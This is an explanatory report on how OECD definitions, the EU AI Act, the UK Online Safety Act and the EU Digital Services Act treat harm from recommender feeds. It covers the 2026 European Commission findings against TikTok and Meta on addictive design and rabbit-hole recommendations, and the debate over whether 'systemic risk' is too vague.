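In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how its apps work for teenagers. Such agreements may protect more people than a verdict would, but they don't establish whether the companies designed their platforms to addict young people, which the companies deny. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027.

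## How laws and international bodies define harm from feeds

Judge Biedscheid wanted legislatures or regulators to deal with feed design. Several have already written definitions of harm that could apply to feeds, although most were addressing a broader subject, such as AI or online content in general. The definitions differ on whether a company has to act before something goes wrong, and on whether harm to society counts.

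### Incidents and hazards at the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed definitions that governments can adapt. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The OECD counts software that produces recommendations as AI, so the definition can apply to feeds. It includes four kinds of harm:

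- harm to the health of a person or group, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An incident is serious if someone dies or the harm is otherwise serious, and each country may decide what "serious" means. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one and that the harm can be prolonged. The definition can therefore cover gradual harm from feeds, such as when months of dieting videos contribute to a girl's eating disorder, even if nobody can name the day it began.

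The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state, such as a short gap between a car and a lorry. If the lorry turned off before a collision, she would call the episode an incident, but the OECD would call it a hazard because it counts near misses as hazards. Under the OECD's definition, only a collision would be an incident. Anyone who combines company safety records with official incident reports would have to translate between the two vocabularies.

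The definitions overlap. "Circumstance" could describe a feed full of dieting videos, and Perset and Aranda say that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. But they serve different purposes. Governments can log events and compare them across countries, while a ranking team needs a state it can measure and keep within a limit.

In February 2025, the OECD followed its definitions with a common framework for reporting incidents. Its 29 criteria include the type and severity of the harm. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article, says the organisation also runs a monitor that collects incidents from public sources. The article acknowledges that psychological harm may be hard to quantify. Harm that develops slowly probably won't appear in such a monitor until a journalist, coroner or court connects it to a feed.

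### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident similarly, and the OECD drew on that definition while the Act was still a proposal. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the OECD's version, it doesn't mention communities.

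The duty to report these incidents falls mainly on companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023, the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final Act left them out. So the company behind the girl's app would probably have no duty under the Act to report her illness, however serious it became.

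The Act also bans some forms of manipulation, whether or not the software is high-risk. One ban covers software that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if she then makes a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, another person or a group. A separate ban covers software that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban fits a 14-year-old's feed better because it doesn't require a manipulative technique, but a regulator would still have to show that the feed materially distorted her behaviour and caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to cause it.

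The European Commission, which enforces much of EU law, published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm. They also treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and follows the user's preferences and controls. That reasoning works for the keen cook who gets recipes, but it is less convincing for the girl in December, whose feed follows preferences it may have helped to create.

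### Physical or psychological harm in the UK

Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, harm means "physical or psychological harm", including harm that people do to themselves or others because of what they have seen. Harm can also come from the way content reaches someone, such as through repetition, so a video that is harmless when seen once may count as harmful if someone is sent it 200 times.

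The Act lists kinds of content that are harmful to children and puts material that promotes eating disorders in the strictest category. Companies must also assess unlisted kinds of content that present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. They have to consider how their algorithms affect the risk before anyone is hurt. Of the definitions described here, the UK's fits the dieting example most closely.

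Adults get much less protection from lawful content. The government dropped proposed duties on "legal but harmful" material for adults in November 2022, after critics objected that companies would remove lawful speech. The remaining protections for adults are mostly optional controls on the largest services. The definition also doesn't cover harm to society beyond harm to individuals.

### Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

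The EU's Digital Services Act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), applies its strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider how severe and probable each risk is.

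The Act lists four groups of systemic risks but gives no one-sentence definition of the term. The first is the spread of illegal content, and the second is negative effects on fundamental rights. Prighter's *Article 34* reproduces the wording of the other two. The third is "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse, elections and public security. The fourth is such effects on gender-based violence, public health and minors, along with "serious negative consequences" to a person's physical and mental well-being.

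The word "serious" qualifies well-being but not the protection of minors. A feed that makes a 14-year-old mildly anxious could therefore meet the threshold, whereas harm to an adult's well-being would have to be serious.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changes to the recommender, against the risks a platform has found. A company can break either article before any user is injured. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people for watching and liking videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and it did not have to prove that the rewards had made anyone compulsive. TikTok withdrew the rewards that summer.

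The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Whose harm counts | Psychological harm | Harm to society | Must harm have occurred? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | People, groups, organisations and the environment | Yes | Yes, including harm to communities | Yes, but it can be gradual | Any listed harm |
| OECD hazard | The same | Yes | Yes | No, but there must be an event or circumstance | Could plausibly lead to an incident |
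| AI Act serious incident | People, property, infrastructure and the environment | If it seriously harms health | Only through infrastructure or rights | Yes | Mostly death or serious harm |
| AI Act manipulation ban | A person or group | Yes | Not separately | No | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely |
| Online Safety Act | Individuals, mainly children if the content is lawful | Yes | No | No | For unlisted content, material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children |
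| Digital Services Act | Individuals and the public | Yes | Yes | No | A foreseeable negative effect, or serious consequences for well-being |

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission began to apply these articles to feed design in 2026. In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could cause. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also describes the app's screen-time tools as too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

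The Commission's evidence included TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of 12- to 15-year-olds spend four to five hours a day on it, according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*.

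These figures measure use rather than harm, but they are relevant to the legal question of whether TikTok looked into a risk it could foresee. Unlike the Los Angeles jury, which had to find that Instagram and YouTube had helped to injure one particular woman, the Commission doesn't have to identify a victim. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

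In July, the European Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, on the same kinds of evidence. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. In the Commission's view, teenagers can easily dismiss even the time limits that Meta switches on for them by default. The Commission wants a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented" but does not say how much less. A separate inquiry into whether Meta's recommenders lead minors down rabbit holes was still open in July.

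### Dieting videos as a systemic risk

The closest match to the dieting example is the European Commission's preliminary finding, on 6 November 2026, that TikTok's main feed, "For You", can harm users by showing them one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and that this can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

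Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including some from the "SkinnyTok" trend. Officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. For the same reason, hazard H-1 concerns the share of dieting videos in a minor's feed.

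The investigators also tested TikTok's remedies, as the audits described earlier would. They concluded that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed don't work, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. This is strong evidence of a hazard if the tests were sound. But officials are keeping the methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which prevents outside researchers from checking how realistic the test accounts were. TikTok can examine the evidence and calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

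The evidence about the loss is less direct. The Commission says that repeated exposure may increase sadness and anxiety, lower self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders. An analysis of videos can't show how often this happens. The Commission may not need to show that, because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects, and TikTok had identified some of the same problems in its own risk assessments.

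Other evidence suggests that TikTok knew of the danger. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that he belonged to a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok had not given this group the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him, but his case shows why Moehring and colleagues would exempt urgent safety fixes from their proposed holdout experiments.

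The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* says possible changes include no longer using viewing time as a signal and testing the algorithm regularly. Relying on explicit requests would help a teenager who stares at dieting videos despite hating them, but it would do little for the girl in December, who would ask for more.

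All these findings were still preliminary in early November 2026. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. In an earlier case against X, the final decision came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At the same pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's addictive design around July 2027 and on rabbit holes in spring 2028, not counting any appeals.

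### A feed that raises hostility

All the cases so far concern individual well-being. Suppose instead that a feed slowly makes two groups more hostile to each other, although every post is legal. Users like the feed and nobody has attacked anyone, but in surveys each group rates the other a degree colder every year.

The OECD's definitions cover the growing hostility between the two groups most easily. Perset and Aranda count people who share a characteristic or activity as a community, so the groups could be religious or political. To call the hostility an incident, someone would have to show that the feed had at least indirectly harmed a community. To call the feed a hazard, they would only have to show that such harm could plausibly follow. But the definitions create no duties until a government adopts them.

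The AI Act would probably not apply. Its list of serious incidents doesn't include hostility itself, only outcomes hostility might lead to, such as a death or a breach of rights, and the feed isn't a high-risk system anyway. To apply the manipulation ban, a regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique, a decision it distorted, and significant harm that resulted or was likely to result. The ban may not cover this case, because feeling a few degrees colder towards one's neighbours may not count as a decision.

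In the UK, whether this counts as harm would depend on who the groups are and how old the users are. The list of material harmful to children includes content that incites hatred based on characteristics such as race or religion, but not content that stirs up one party's supporters against another's. A regulator could still try to show that the political posts carried a material risk of significant psychological harm to an appreciable number of children. If all the users were adults, the regulator would have little to enforce.

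The Digital Services Act is the only binding law of the three that clearly covers the case, through "civic discourse" and perhaps "public security". The Commission would have to show that hostility between the groups is a negative effect on civic discourse, that the company could have foreseen its recommender contributing to it, and that the company failed to assess the risk properly or take reasonable measures to reduce it. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues would help show foreseeability, since changing the number of hostile posts in people's X feeds changed how they felt about the other party. The company could cite the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, in which five redesigned feeds barely reduced polarization, and argue that a redesign would be out of proportion to the benefit.

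No such case has tested the law. The closest is a set of proceedings that the European Commission opened after Romania's constitutional court annulled an election in which TikTok was accused of amplifying one candidate. The proceedings include TikTok's recommender, but they focus on coordinated manipulation and political advertising, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. TikTok devoted eight pages of its own risk assessment to elections and civic discourse. When platforms published their second round of assessments in November 2025, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress on these subjects.

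### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Critics have complained about the wording since the law took effect. AlgorithmWatch (2023), a German campaign group, called it "remarkably quiet" on how companies should assess their risks. Auditors have no numerical standard for civic discourse comparable to the two-second gap they can check for in a car's driving, so two auditors could read the same assessment and reasonably disagree about whether the company had done enough.

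DSA Observatory's *What do we talk about when we talk about risk?* argues that Article 34's broad categories can be turned into concrete risks in almost endless ways, and that choosing among them is a political decision. Consulting the people most affected doesn't remove that choice, because a company has to know what the risk is before it can tell whom it affects. Leveson would probably agree that people have to choose which losses count. The objection is that Article 34 gives the first choice to the companies, which have an interest in a short list.

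Regulators could narrow down what counts as harm. Their first joint attempt was a report on the main systemic risks by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) objects that the report covers only risks that have already materialised, although the law also includes foreseeable ones. A list of past harms would be a poor starting point for a hazard analysis. The report also doesn't make clear which sources support which claims.

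Authorities may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know what it requires. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the Digital Services Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll and autoplay, so a company could plausibly claim that it couldn't have foreseen an order to disable those features. Morgan thinks the harm is real, but he expects the findings against Meta to be hard to defend in court and thinks they work better as an opening offer in a negotiation.

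Vagueness can also threaten lawful speech. A company that faces an $11 billion fine and doesn't know what counts as a violation may demote anything that looks risky. In the hostility example, the easiest measure would be to demote angry political posts, including a minority's posts about how the majority treats it. The Commission replies that it regulates design and doesn't rule on individual posts. This fits the TikTok case, where officials said they weren't asking for removals. But a ranking change that halves the audience for a lawful opinion still affects the person who holds it. The Board accepts in its report that "over-moderation" can itself damage civic discourse and free expression, according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. A platform could therefore be at fault for demoting too little or too much, and there is no figure for either.

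Defenders of the broad wording answer that a fixed list would miss new harms. Lawmakers who finished the Act in 2022 could have listed infinite scroll and autoplay, but might well not have foreseen an app that pays people to watch videos. Such an app, TikTok Lite, appeared two years later, and the general duty to assess risks already covered it. Trends such as SkinnyTok can also spread, and their vocabulary can change, far faster than a parliament can amend a law.

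The reply justifies broad wording for the duty to look for risks, because a company loses little by considering a risk that turns out to be minor. It is a weaker defence of fining a company for not adopting a design that no rule mentioned. Morgan points out that the Commission can already publish guidelines on specific risks after public consultation, and that it has issued guidelines on protecting minors under another article. The Commission could use this power to set a measure for rabbit holes, such as the number of minors whose feeds exceed a set share of dieting videos, and revise it when the next trend appears.

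In September 2026, the Commission also proposed a more specific law for children, the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to them. An auditor could check that rule by inspecting the ranking formula, though a company might comply by adding one survey question with a tiny weight.
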